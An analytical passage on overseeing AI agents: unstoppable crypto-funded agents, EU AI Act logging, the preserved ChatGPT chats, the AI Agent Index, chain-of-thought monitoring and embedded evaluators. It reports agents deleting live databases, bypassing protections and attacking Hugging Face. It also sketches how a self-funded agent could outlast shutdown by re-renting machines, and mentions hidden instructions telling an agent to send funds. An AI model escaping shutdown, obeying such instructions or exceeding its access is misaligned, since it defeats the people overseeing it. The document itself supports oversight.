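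It is less clear how far users have since returned. Cristodaro and colleagues describe a limited recovery in their abstract, but their analysis shows no visible rebound after the sanctions ended. They also report that the Ethereum pools, which had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months. But their totals for deposits and withdrawals imply that the pools still held about 148,000 ether in June 2025. Unless a lot of money returned after the first 18 months, one of these figures must be wrong. The evidence that activity fell just after the sanctions is much stronger than the evidence for a lasting loss of funds.

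An outsider can do this arithmetic because the ledger is public and lists every deposit and withdrawal. No single person can quietly alter an entry. In these respects, the ledger is a better audit record than most of the agent logs discussed earlier, but it doesn't identify the person behind each address.

Investigators can sometimes work that out from users' mistakes, such as withdrawing immediately after a deposit or reusing an old address. These mistakes also make other users easier to trace. If three of the five depositors in Anna's pool make them, an observer can rule out their deposits, and the chance of matching Anna's withdrawal to her deposit rises from one in five to one in two. Tracing the money might lead the police to a thief, but it wouldn't let them stop the pool from paying out.

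### Agents with their own money

Some developers want to build AI agents that are similarly independent of their creators. Such an agent would hold the secret key to its own cryptocurrency wallet and spend the money in it on renting computing power. It would run in sealed hardware (a trusted execution environment), where even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter the running program. Apple's Private Cloud Compute protects users' data in a similar way, but an identifiable company runs it.

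*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a full system of this kind. It notes that ordinary cloud companies require human payment methods. In its system, owners of graphics processors would instead advertise their machines on a blockchain, and agents would bid for them. Some parts already exist. For example, anyone can offer or rent computing power on networks such as Akash and io.net.

The clearest deployed example is Spore.fun, which Hu and Rong studied. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token and pays for its own sealed computing through the Phala network. When its token's market value passes a threshold, the agent creates another with slightly different settings, such as how often it posts. The system has produced five generations. Hu and Rong report that the original deployers can't inspect the agents, seize their money or shut them down.

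Such agents are still unusual. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that today's agents typically depend on computing power and tools that a human operator provides. They describe agents that sustain themselves without people as a near-term possibility.

Even Spore.fun's agents are easier to stop than a Tornado Cash pool. A pool is a short program copied across Ethereum's whole network, and it sits idle until a user pays to run it. A large AI model needs too much computing to run that way, so it has to run on particular machines that someone must keep paying for. If a machine costs $2 an hour, an agent with $5,000 and no income will stop after about 15 weeks.

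| Part of the agent | Who can still interfere |
|---|---|
| Rules in an unchangeable smart contract | Nobody, unless the people running the blockchain agree to change the ledger itself |
| Wallet | Only someone with the key can spend from it, but issuers can freeze some tokens and exchanges can refuse them |
| Sealed machine | Its owner can't read or alter the program but can cut the power; the chip's maker can stop vouching for the hardware |
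| Model | Nobody can recall downloaded weights, but a host can refuse requests to a hosted model |
| Websites and other services | Each can block the agent |
| Income | Customers can stop paying, and investors can stop buying the agent's token |

Each of these controls has limits. If an agent has saved an encrypted copy of itself and its key elsewhere, it can rent a new machine when the first one shuts down, so stopping it might require many suppliers to act together. The chip's maker could withdraw its backing from a whole type of hardware, but that would also affect everyone else who relies on that hardware.

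Hu and Rong therefore argue that governments should focus on the people who build the underlying systems, such as hardware makers and blockchain maintainers. They discuss two draft standards for Ethereum. One would set up public registers of agents' identities and reputations, and only registered agents could build a reputation there. The other would use a smart contract to hold the payment for an agent's work until an evaluator confirmed that the work was done.

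The second standard is a form of mediation that works even if nobody knows who deployed the agent. But neither draft is widely used, and an agent could avoid both by working on another blockchain. Someone would also have to decide who may act as an evaluator, and Hu and Rong worry that such decisions would give technical designers a lot of power with little democratic oversight.

### Promises and repairs

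Builders have serious reasons for wanting agents that nobody can override. A government trying to silence an agent that distributes banned news would have no single company to pressure. Sealed hardware can also hide users' conversations from the agent's developer. *Incentivized Symbiosis* (2024) presents protection from tampering, even by an agent's creators, as a benefit of this design.

The argument from promises is more specific. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an exchange that promises to process customers' orders without first looking at them to adjust its own orders. The exchange has a reason to keep its promise because customers can sue. An AI agent could make the same promise, but the survey notes that agents respond less than people do to the threat of lawsuits or lost reputation. Sealed hardware instead lets customers check that the agent is running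 the code it promised to use, much as a phone checks Apple's servers before sending them data.

This proves which code ran, but not that the code is correct. Suppose a sealed agent sells flight-delay insurance, and a bug makes it pay every claim twice. Customers could verify that it was running the promised program, but it would still overpay until the money ran out. PocketOS recovered its deleted database because Railway could still intervene. If nobody can intervene, a similar mistake is permanent.

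Giving up control is easier to defend for a Tornado Cash pool than for an AI agent. A pool follows a few fixed rules that specialists can examine before anyone makes them permanent. A language model may respond badly to a message that no tester thought of, such as a hidden instruction to send funds it controls to a stranger. Someone is also more likely to need to correct an agent eventually if it can do more.

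Developers can keep partial control of a smart contract. The contract can allow changes but delay them until, say, seven days after a public announcement. Users who distrust a change can then withdraw their money before it takes effect, and the developers can still repair a fault. For emergencies, the contract might let any three of five independent organisations pause the agent, so that no organisation could do so alone. Hu and Rong also suggest sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless people renew it.

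These arrangements are somewhat less resistant to censorship, because a government could pressure three of the five organisations. They might also lose the protection that the Fifth Circuit gave Tornado Cash's pools, since the court's reasoning depended on nobody having any control. The insurance agent's developers would then have to accept a greater risk of sanctions to keep the power to stop the double payments.

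## The EU's logging duty and the order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

Developers who keep the power to correct an agent may take on legal risk by doing so, unless the law requires every developer to keep it. The EU's AI Act requires makers of systems it classes as high-risk to build in logging and a way for people to intervene, but these duties have not started yet and will not cover most agents. In 2025 an American court went further for a few months by making OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

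### Logs, retention and a stop button

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use. The Act defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.

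Article 12 lists required log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The last item resembles the approval field that was missing in the misdirected email case. Providers of all other systems have to work out which events are relevant. The article also does not require logs to be protected from alteration. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an explainer from a German engineering association, describes the logging mechanism as internal to the system, so an outsider would have to trust the system's own records.

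Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change either period. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a software guide, gives a ten-year log retention period for some high-risk systems, but the Act's ten-year period applies to technical documentation, not to logs.

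Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. The safe state matters for agents because stopping one can leave a task half-finished, such as when it has paid a refund but not yet marked it as paid.

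A stop button is less useful when an agent makes a mistake quickly. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's live data in nine seconds, before anyone could have stopped it. Article 14 requires oversight measures to match a system's risks and autonomy. It does not explicitly require a check before each dangerous action, but a regulator could argue that a fast agent needs one.

### Later dates and a late standard

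The EU postponed all of this through amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, 16 months later than planned. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from most of them unless its design changes significantly.

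The delay came partly because the technical standards were late, as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the part of the Act the standard covers. The international standard for logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025. Until the EU recognises a logging standard, providers have to decide for themselves which events are "relevant", and may learn only from a regulator that they were wrong.

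### Which agents the duties cover

Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but the logging duty applies only to high-risk ones. An agent can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its intended use is on the Annex III list, which includes recruitment, education and the administration of justice.

Few of the agents in the earlier cases would qualify. Neither issuing refunds nor writing software is on the list, so Article 12 probably would not have required logging for the shop's agent or the coding agents at SaaStr and PocketOS. Someone who runs OpenClaw for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act. The July amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that only assist users, automate work or make a service more efficient, which describes most agents.

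General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their makers don't design them for one use. *Regulating AI Agents* describes draft guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including the instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials present such uses as feasible. If adopted, the guidelines would classify many office agents as high-risk, though providers could avoid this by wording their documents carefully.

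Separate rules apply to the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice sets out how these companies should assess serious risks, including how a model behaves as part of an agent, and how they should monitor the model after release. The rules and the code don't give a shop's customer a record of an individual refund.

### Products and divided duties

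*Regulating AI Agents* criticises the Act's focus on separate products, which assumes that a system's risk stays fairly stable after it goes on sale. The article's main counterexample is an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business. The first version sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same software, used by different people at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

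The article's second criticism is that the Act divides responsibility among the model's developer, the system's provider and the deployer, although none of them knows everything the others know. The developer understands the model best but cannot foresee every tool and setting customers will use it with. The deployer knows the setting but relies on others for information about the model.

One good reply is that the logging duty lasts for the system's lifetime, and the rules on monitoring after sale exist because risks change. Another is that dividing duties can be efficient. As the article accepts, it is easier to stop a model reproducing sensitive training data by changing the model once than by changing every agent built on it. The July amendments also require a provider to help a customer whose new use makes the provider's system high-risk. The provider must supply technical documents,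 describe known failures and give access for testing.

### An office agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a software vendor sells an office agent that reads email, edits spreadsheets and writes reports, using another company's hosted model. In January 2028 a manager at a logistics firm asks it to read 300 applications for a warehouse job and pick the best 20. The firm has used the agent for recruitment, which is on the Annex III list. The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, which might include renaming the attached files, but it does not exempt systems that profile people, and ranking applicants involves profiling them.

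The duties then depend on what the vendor wrote before the sale.

| | Vendor allows recruitment, or excludes it only in a disclaimer | Vendor clearly excludes recruitment everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's developer** | No Article 12 duty for supplying the model alone | No Article 12 duty for supplying the model alone |
| **Agent's vendor** | Must build in logging and keep the logs it controls | No logging duty, and probably no duty to help the employer |
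| **Employer** | Must keep the logs it controls and assign a trained person to oversee the agent | Probably becomes the provider, so must also ensure that the agent can produce the logs |

The second column shows a gap in the duty to help a customer, which does not apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. So the wording that keeps the vendor's agent out of the high-risk class would probably also free the vendor from helping the employer. The employer would have a provider's duties for software it did not write and may not be able to change. If the agent records only the names of its tools, the employer can't lawfully use it this way, but the manager who typed the request may not know that.

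This result is partly defensible, because a vendor that honestly excludes recruitment should not be held responsible for a customer who ignores the exclusion. But it does little for the applicants. A better design would have the vendor's software detect requests to rank applicants and either refuse them or switch on fuller logging, which would be more useful than repeating the exclusion in a contract.

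Suppose an applicant whom the agent ranked 214th suspects discrimination. The Act lets people ask the deployer to explain the role that a high-risk system played in a significant decision about them. To answer properly, the employer needs the manager's criteria, the application text as the model received it, the ranking, and a record of whether the manager opened any applications below the top 20. A log reading "300 files read, spreadsheet created" might help someone find a software fault, but the employer could not use it to explain the ranking.

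These records may be split among the vendor, which has the tool calls, the employer, which has the finished spreadsheet, and the model's developer, which keeps the prompts for as long as its contract allows. Articles 19 and 26 apply only to logs that the provider or deployer controls, and Article 12 does not require companies to link their records to one another's. If the agent ranked the applications on 10 January and everyone kept the logs for the minimum six months, the logs could all be gone by 11 July. An applicant who complained in September would be too late, unless a regulator decided that recruitment calls for a longer period.

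### The order to keep deleted chats

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and other newspapers brought similar claims. They wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles or helping readers get around paywalls. OpenAI normally erased deleted conversations within 30 days, as it did "temporary" chats, which never appear in a user's history. The newspapers feared that people who had used ChatGPT to avoid paying for news would be especially likely to delete their conversations.

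On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that the order would force it to break its promises to users and that the newspapers were guessing about who deleted what. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

The order covered people using ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid plans, and most businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI said it did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans or API customers with zero-retention contracts. The order therefore applied to a person's temporary chat about a medical problem, but not to the conversations of a bank that had negotiated a zero-retention contract. One user tried to intervene, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Judge Wang rejected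 this argument because the order required a company to keep records for a lawsuit and did not give them to the government.

The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the two sides that Wang approved in October. OpenAI returned to its usual deletion schedule but had to keep what it had already saved and go on preserving data from certain accounts that the newspapers had identified.

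OpenAI and the newspapers' lawyers also disagreed about which conversations the lawyers could read. The lawyers had asked for 120 million and settled for a random sample of 20 million, from which OpenAI would remove identifying details. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. It argued that more than 99.99 per cent had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026. Both judges thought that removing identifying details and restricting who could see the material protected users sufficiently.

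The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, so it contained nothing that users wrote while the preservation order was in force. The order also could not recover chats from that period that OpenAI had already erased. It therefore looks burdensome for its known benefit, though the preserved chats may still have been useful. The order applied to a vast number of people because the court did not know whose conversations would matter.

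The newspapers still had a fair point, because OpenAI alone decided what to delete and had an interest in the outcome. If the court had allowed the deletions to continue, nobody could have tested the claim that the missing chats were no different from the rest.

### The privacy objection

European and British data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and to keep it no longer than necessary. In a January 2026 report on agents, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) raised the concern that agents may retain information "just because it might be useful in the future", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. The ICO described the report as early thinking and asked organisations not to treat it as guidance, according to NAVEX's *Key data protection considerations for agentic AI in the UK*.

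An audit record is easier to justify than data kept in case it proves useful, because it has a definite purpose. But nobody knows in advance which run will lead to a dispute, so a company has to keep records of many harmless runs. For high-risk systems, it can at least cite the AI Act's logging duty as a reason. The operator of an ordinary refund agent has to justify for itself each field it keeps and how long it keeps it.

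Agents also collect data about people who never chose to use them. Someone who chats about their own health knows what they typed, but the 300 applicants sent their details to an employer and may not know that the text also went to an agent's vendor and a model's developer. Each extra copy makes an investigation easier, but it also gives thieves another place to steal the data from.

The ICO is now asking for better records as well as less data. On 8 October 2026 it announced that it had made enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports the regulator's account that agents had in some cases bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels, and that some had reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a website for sharing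 AI models. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". These are only enquiries, and Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, points out that the ICO had not found anyone in breach.

The same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests across six themes. In one, the ICO asks about structured logs that record an agent's identity beside its actions and reveal tampering. In another, it asks about audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. It also asks whether legal uncertainty has delayed or prevented companies' use of agents. The ICO will use the answers in preparing guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, though it admits that "policy alone can't address many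 of the challenges".

A privacy regulator has reason to want logs, because without a record of whose data an agent opened, a company can't tell people that it has leaked their details. The conflict is over how much text to keep and for how long. A record that the agent opened application 214 at 10:41 reveals far less about the applicant than a copy of the application would, but it is also far less useful for explaining the ranking.

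### Records that help the other side

A company that keeps detailed logs may be storing evidence against itself. If the logistics firm's records show that its agent marked down applicants with foreign names, a court can order the firm to hand over those records. The applicants may also be able to demand copies of their own data. If hackers steal the logs, the firm may have to notify everyone named in them.

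Under American law, a company generally has to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Until then, it may usually delete them on its ordinary schedule. A court can penalise a company that destroys evidence after that point, and if the company meant to keep the evidence from its opponent, the court can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the company. But if the company's AI agent never recorded its reasons for ranking people, or deleted them every night long before any complaint, the company may have nothing to produce and face no penalty.

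Records can also protect the company. They may defeat the claim if they show that the manager read all 300 applications and changed the agent's ranking. But the company has to decide what to record before it knows what evidence it will need. A legal minimum such as the Act's six months helps because competitors have to take the same risk, but only if the law also specifies enough of what the records must contain to make them useful.

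### Keeping less without losing the evidence

Redaction removes or replaces sensitive details. It works well for card numbers, which an investigator seldom needs, but badly for free text, because someone who describes a rare illness and their job in a small town may be recognisable without a name. In the screening case, redaction could also destroy evidence, because the applicants' names may have influenced the ranking. The employer could instead replace each name with a code and store the list matching codes to names separately, so that an auditor can restore the names for a test.

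Sealed storage keeps the full text but makes it hard to access. The employer could encrypt its logs and split the key with an outside body, so that neither could open them alone without, for example, a court order. This would stop a curious employee from browsing through applications, but a court could still order the logs opened, and users who want their words erased may not be satisfied with a promise that few people can read them. OpenAI kept the chats preserved under the 2025 order in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, but many users still objected.

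The system can erase an entry's text without breaking the hash chain if it first calculates a fingerprint of each text together with a random number, and then builds the chain from those fingerprints. In a chain built directly from the texts, erasing one would make its fingerprint impossible to check. With the fingerprint design, an auditor could still see that entry 214 had existed and that nobody had replaced it, but could no longer read it. The system erases the random number along with the text, so that nobody can guess a short text such as "application rejected" and check the guess against the fingerprint.

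The most practical compromise is probably for the employer to delete logs after six months by default but keep those that bear on a complaint. The agreement that ended OpenAI's blanket duty moved in this direction by limiting further preservation to particular accounts. To isolate the relevant logs quickly, a company needs records it can separate by user, task and date, which is another choice developers have to make early.

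Even a narrow hold can cover many people. An auditor has to compare applicant 214's application with others to find out whether the agent treated that applicant unfairly, so the employer must freeze all 300. A hold also cannot save anything the company has already deleted. An applicant who receives only a rejection may not suspect that an agent was involved until long after six months, so the employer should tell applicants about the agent when they apply.

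## What thirty deployed agents disclose and what developers have reason to preserve

The AI Act's logging duties have not started and will not cover most agents, so for now developers largely decide for themselves what to record and disclose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published by Staufer, Feng and colleagues in February 2026, examined what developers had decided for 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025.

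### How the researchers chose and coded the agents

The researchers used language models to find 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things outside the conversation and adapt to new tasks. It also needed some prominence, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The public had to be able to use it for general work without writing software. That left 12 chat assistants with tools, five browser agents, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

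Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all. Each researcher handled the same fields for all 30 agents, which helped keep the standard consistent, and a second person checked every entry. The researchers wrote "None" where they had confirmed a feature was absent and "None found" where they had only failed to find it. Developers had four weeks to send corrections but sent substantive comments on only four agents.

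The team read public documents and tried some products, but did not test how any agent behaved. A company that keeps excellent private logs can therefore look the same in the Index as a company that keeps none. The Index also leaves out specialised agents and relies on documents in English and Mandarin. Some of its counts have changed since it was announced in February. The University of Cambridge's announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives 198 fields with no information, while the later paper gives 227, but the main figures stayed the same.

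### What the Index found

| Feature | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Names at least one security or compliance standard | 25 |
| Documents a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Runs a scheme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| Offers no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hits a limit | 12 |
| Publishes a stable name and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Has a system card for the agent itself | 4 |
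| Signs its web requests | 1 |
| Has no documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a system and what risks it found. Four agents have their own cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One case study in the paper counts only two, but the paper's findings and the university's announcement both give four. Other developers tend to rely on documents about the underlying model, which contain little about what happens once a harness gives that model memory and a payment tool. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers disclose safety tests of the agent itself for only these four.

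ChatGPT Agent is the one that signs its requests. Six others make their traffic look like a person's ordinary browsing.

The figure of 12 for usage monitoring refers to the monitoring customers get, and developers may see more. For many of the business platforms, the researchers could not tell from public documents whether customers can monitor individual runs.

Almost all the agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Only the companies behind those families and the Chinese developers run models of their own. This gives the three companies hosting those families an unusually wide view of what agents are doing, and an outside evaluator who examines the three families learns something about most of the market. But if one of the three companies made its models harder to oversee, dozens of products might become harder to oversee too.

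The common features in the table mostly serve whoever buys the agent. A buyer wants a stop control and a security certificate. Few agents have disclosure or signed requests, which would mainly help others, such as the operators of websites the agent visits or the people who receive its email. Part of the difference may be in what companies publicize, since they advertise what their customers ask about. But an undocumented label is of little use to website operators who don't know to look for it.

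### Reasons to keep oversight features

Business customers are probably the strongest influence. A bank has to explain its decisions to its own regulator, so it may refuse to buy an agent that leaves no usable records. The Index fits this account, listing compliance standards for 25 agents but AI safety frameworks for only 15. But these standards mostly concern data security. HubSpot, for example, has data-protection certificates for its agent builder and has paid for outside security testing, but it publishes neither the method nor the results. It does require approval for an agent's actions by default, though customers can turn this off. Customers may also ask for less oversight, as they did when they persuaded Anthropic to drop its 30-day retention rule.

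Developers also need records to fix their own software. Ten of the 30 agents show a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, and six more show a summary. Developers tend to keep such traces even when no rule requires it, because they would be the first affected by losing them. The traces may still lack the approvals and identities that Nian and colleagues found missing from debugging tools.

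Liability gives companies reason both to keep records and to avoid keeping them, because records can defeat a claim or prove it. An insurer might give companies a decisive reason to keep them by refusing to cover an agent without good records, since it would otherwise struggle to tell real losses from invented ones. Chan and colleagues suggest a role for insurers, but their proposal isn't evidence of what insurers do.

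Concern for reputation has produced the quickest results. Replit separated its test and live databases within days of the SaaStr deletion becoming public, and Railway extended its 48-hour delay after PocketOS lost its data. A larger response followed in September 2026, after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. Anthropic and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies also reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. That suggests competition can sometimes raise standards, at least while the public is paying attention.

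### Reasons to drop them

Tests of Aegis showed that oversight takes little computing power. The larger burdens are engineers' time, storage and agreeing on formats with other companies. American brokers and exchanges took twelve years to complete their audit trail, even under a legal order to build one.

Delay matters more in a fast-moving market. Of the 30 agents, 24 were released or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. A developer that spends three months building a proper audit record may lose customers to a rival in that time.

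Staufer and colleagues found that the nine agents with published capability scores often lack published safety tests. They call this a weaker form of "safety washing", in which companies publish reassuring principles and hold back the evidence. A more charitable explanation is that some safety evidence would help competitors or attackers, and both explanations can be true of the same company.

A developer may also fear that identifying its agent will get the agent blocked. Perplexity chose not to identify its shopping agent to Amazon, and Amazon blocked an OpenAI agent that identified itself. The developers of the six agents whose traffic resembles ordinary browsing may have the same fear, though the Index did not ask developers for their reasons.

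Finally, much of the harm falls on people who have no contract with the developer. If an agent emails a patient's details to a stranger, the patient had no say in which agent the clinic bought. The clinic may eventually pay something, but usually only if the patient finds out. Many business platforms also let their customers decide whether to disclose that an AI is being used, and a customer who expects complaints has little reason to disclose it.

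### Two rival developers

These pressures can lead companies to drop a safeguard that they would all prefer to keep. Suppose developers A and B sell competing shopping agents, and each must decide whether to keep a safeguard that slows its agent down a little. The figures here are invented for illustration:

- Each developer earns $10 million a year before counting the safeguard.
- Keeping the safeguard costs a developer $2 million.
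- Each developer that drops it causes incidents that make people distrust shopping agents in general, which costs A and B $2 million each.
- If only one developer drops it, customers worth $3 million switch from one company to the other.

The result depends on which way those customers move. The table shows yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| Choices | Customers move to the faster agent | Customers move to the safer agent |
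|---|---|---|
| Both keep the safeguard | A 8, B 8 | A 8, B 8 |
| A drops it, B keeps it | A 11, B 3 | A 5, B 9 |
| A keeps it, B drops it | A 3, B 11 | A 9, B 5 |
| Both drop it | A 6, B 6 | A 6, B 6 |

When customers prefer speed, A earns more by dropping the safeguard, whether B keeps it (11 rather than 8) or drops it (6 rather than 3). The same is true of B, so both drop it and earn 6 each, although a rule requiring both to keep it would have given them 8 each. A developer in this position could sincerely campaign for such a law and still drop the safeguard until the law took effect.

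But when customers prefer safety, A earns more by keeping the safeguard, whether B keeps it (8 instead of 5) or drops it (9 instead of 6). Both keep it, so no rule is necessary.

Let *c* be the cost of the safeguard, *t* the value of the customers a developer gains by dropping it alone, and *s* the cost of one developer's incidents to each of the two developers. Dropping the safeguard pays when *c* + *t* > *s*, and both developers do better under a common rule when *c* < 2*s*. In the first case *t* is 3, so dropping pays because 5 is more than 2, and a common rule would help because 2 is less than 4. In the second case *t* is −3, and dropping no longer pays.

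The most worrying case is when incidents hurt only outsiders, so *s* is zero. If customers still prefer speed, both developers drop the safeguard and earn 10 each. A rule would lose them $2 million each, so neither wants one, and they are unlikely to ask a legislature for it even if the agents do $50 million of damage to other people.

A business buyer may insist on good logs and also prefer an agent that websites don't block. Its supplier then has reason to keep the logs but omit the identification that would let websites block the agent, which is roughly the pattern in the Index. Customers can reward only what they can check, and confirming that an agent has a stop button is much easier than confirming that its logs would hold up in a dispute two years later.

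### Readable reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, is useful for oversight, although it came about largely as a by-product of how developers build models. If the refund agent writes, "The limit is $25, so I'll request $20 three times," a person or program reading this could stop the run before the first refund.

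In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers could lose the ability to read models' reasoning, which the paper's subtitle calls "a new and fragile opportunity". The group included staff of rival companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, along with government and independent researchers. They asked developers to consider how decisions made in building models would affect that ability. The request was mild, and the researchers' signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

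*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why monitoring a model's written reasoning is both promising and fragile. On a hard enough problem, a model has to work through the steps in text, much as a person needs paper for long multiplication. A monitor can then search that text for signs that the model intends to misbehave.

Changes in training could make a model's written reasoning less useful for oversight. A developer usually rewards a model for getting the right result, which doesn't require the reasoning to stay in clear English. Rewarding reasoning that looks harmless is risky too, because the model may learn to produce harmless-looking text without behaving any better. Designs that use latent reasoning could remove the text completely, because the model carries its intermediate steps forward as internal numbers instead of words.

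The incentives resemble those in the payoff table. If latent reasoning made models faster or more capable, a developer that adopted it would gain customers, and its rivals would be under pressure to follow. Few customers would object, since most never see the raw reasoning. But developers rely on readable reasoning to find out why a model failed, so losing it would immediately make failures harder for them to diagnose.

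Measurement would at least show whether it was disappearing. The same paper proposes two measures that are practical for routine use. Legibility is how well a human can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains everything a human would need to reach the same answer. "Photo shows crack, within 30 days, so refund" does well on both. "The customer wants a refund, so I will approve it" is legible but has poor coverage, because it leaves out why the customer qualifies. Any developer can run the method, which uses a standard prompt to have a language model score samples of reasoning. A good score shows that the text is readable and sufficient, but does not prove that the written reasons caused the action.

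The evidence that 2026 models kept readable reasoning is encouraging but incomplete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. So these companies' best models were still reasoning in text at that point, and the companies were willing to show that text to an outsider.

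It is harder to establish whether the text would reveal a serious problem. The research group Apollo Research began investigating this and three other questions at OpenAI in November, in a project due to last four months. An answer from inside the company should be worth more than a promise, because OpenAI could keep every model reasoning in fluent English and the text could still leave out the important steps.

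### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Apollo's project is an example of a new arrangement in which outside evaluators work within an AI company. Previously, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the company's own monitoring or how staff respond to its alerts.

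Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026, comparing them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR's team had started work with access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks. They can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

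METR described its own terms the day before Anthropic's announcement. It wants the right to disclose whether a company has removed anything from a report, and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed material. This would at least let readers tell how much they are taking on trust.

The first results, on 5 November, show both the value and the limits of this. METR had been studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold", which Anthropic had set for itself. A company with full control over the report would have had good reason to cut that sentence.

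METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and it lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know where the gaps are but cannot check whether METR drew the right conclusion from what it saw. In its report on the pilot from early 2026, by contrast, METR found that no other removed information had mattered to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The public may see less of the evidence as evaluators get closer to a company's most valuable work.

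### OpenAI's narrower version

On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The programme that followed on 16 November is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control.
- METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind to date, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed.
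- Transluce is reviewing the company's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of its pilot as six weeks.
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

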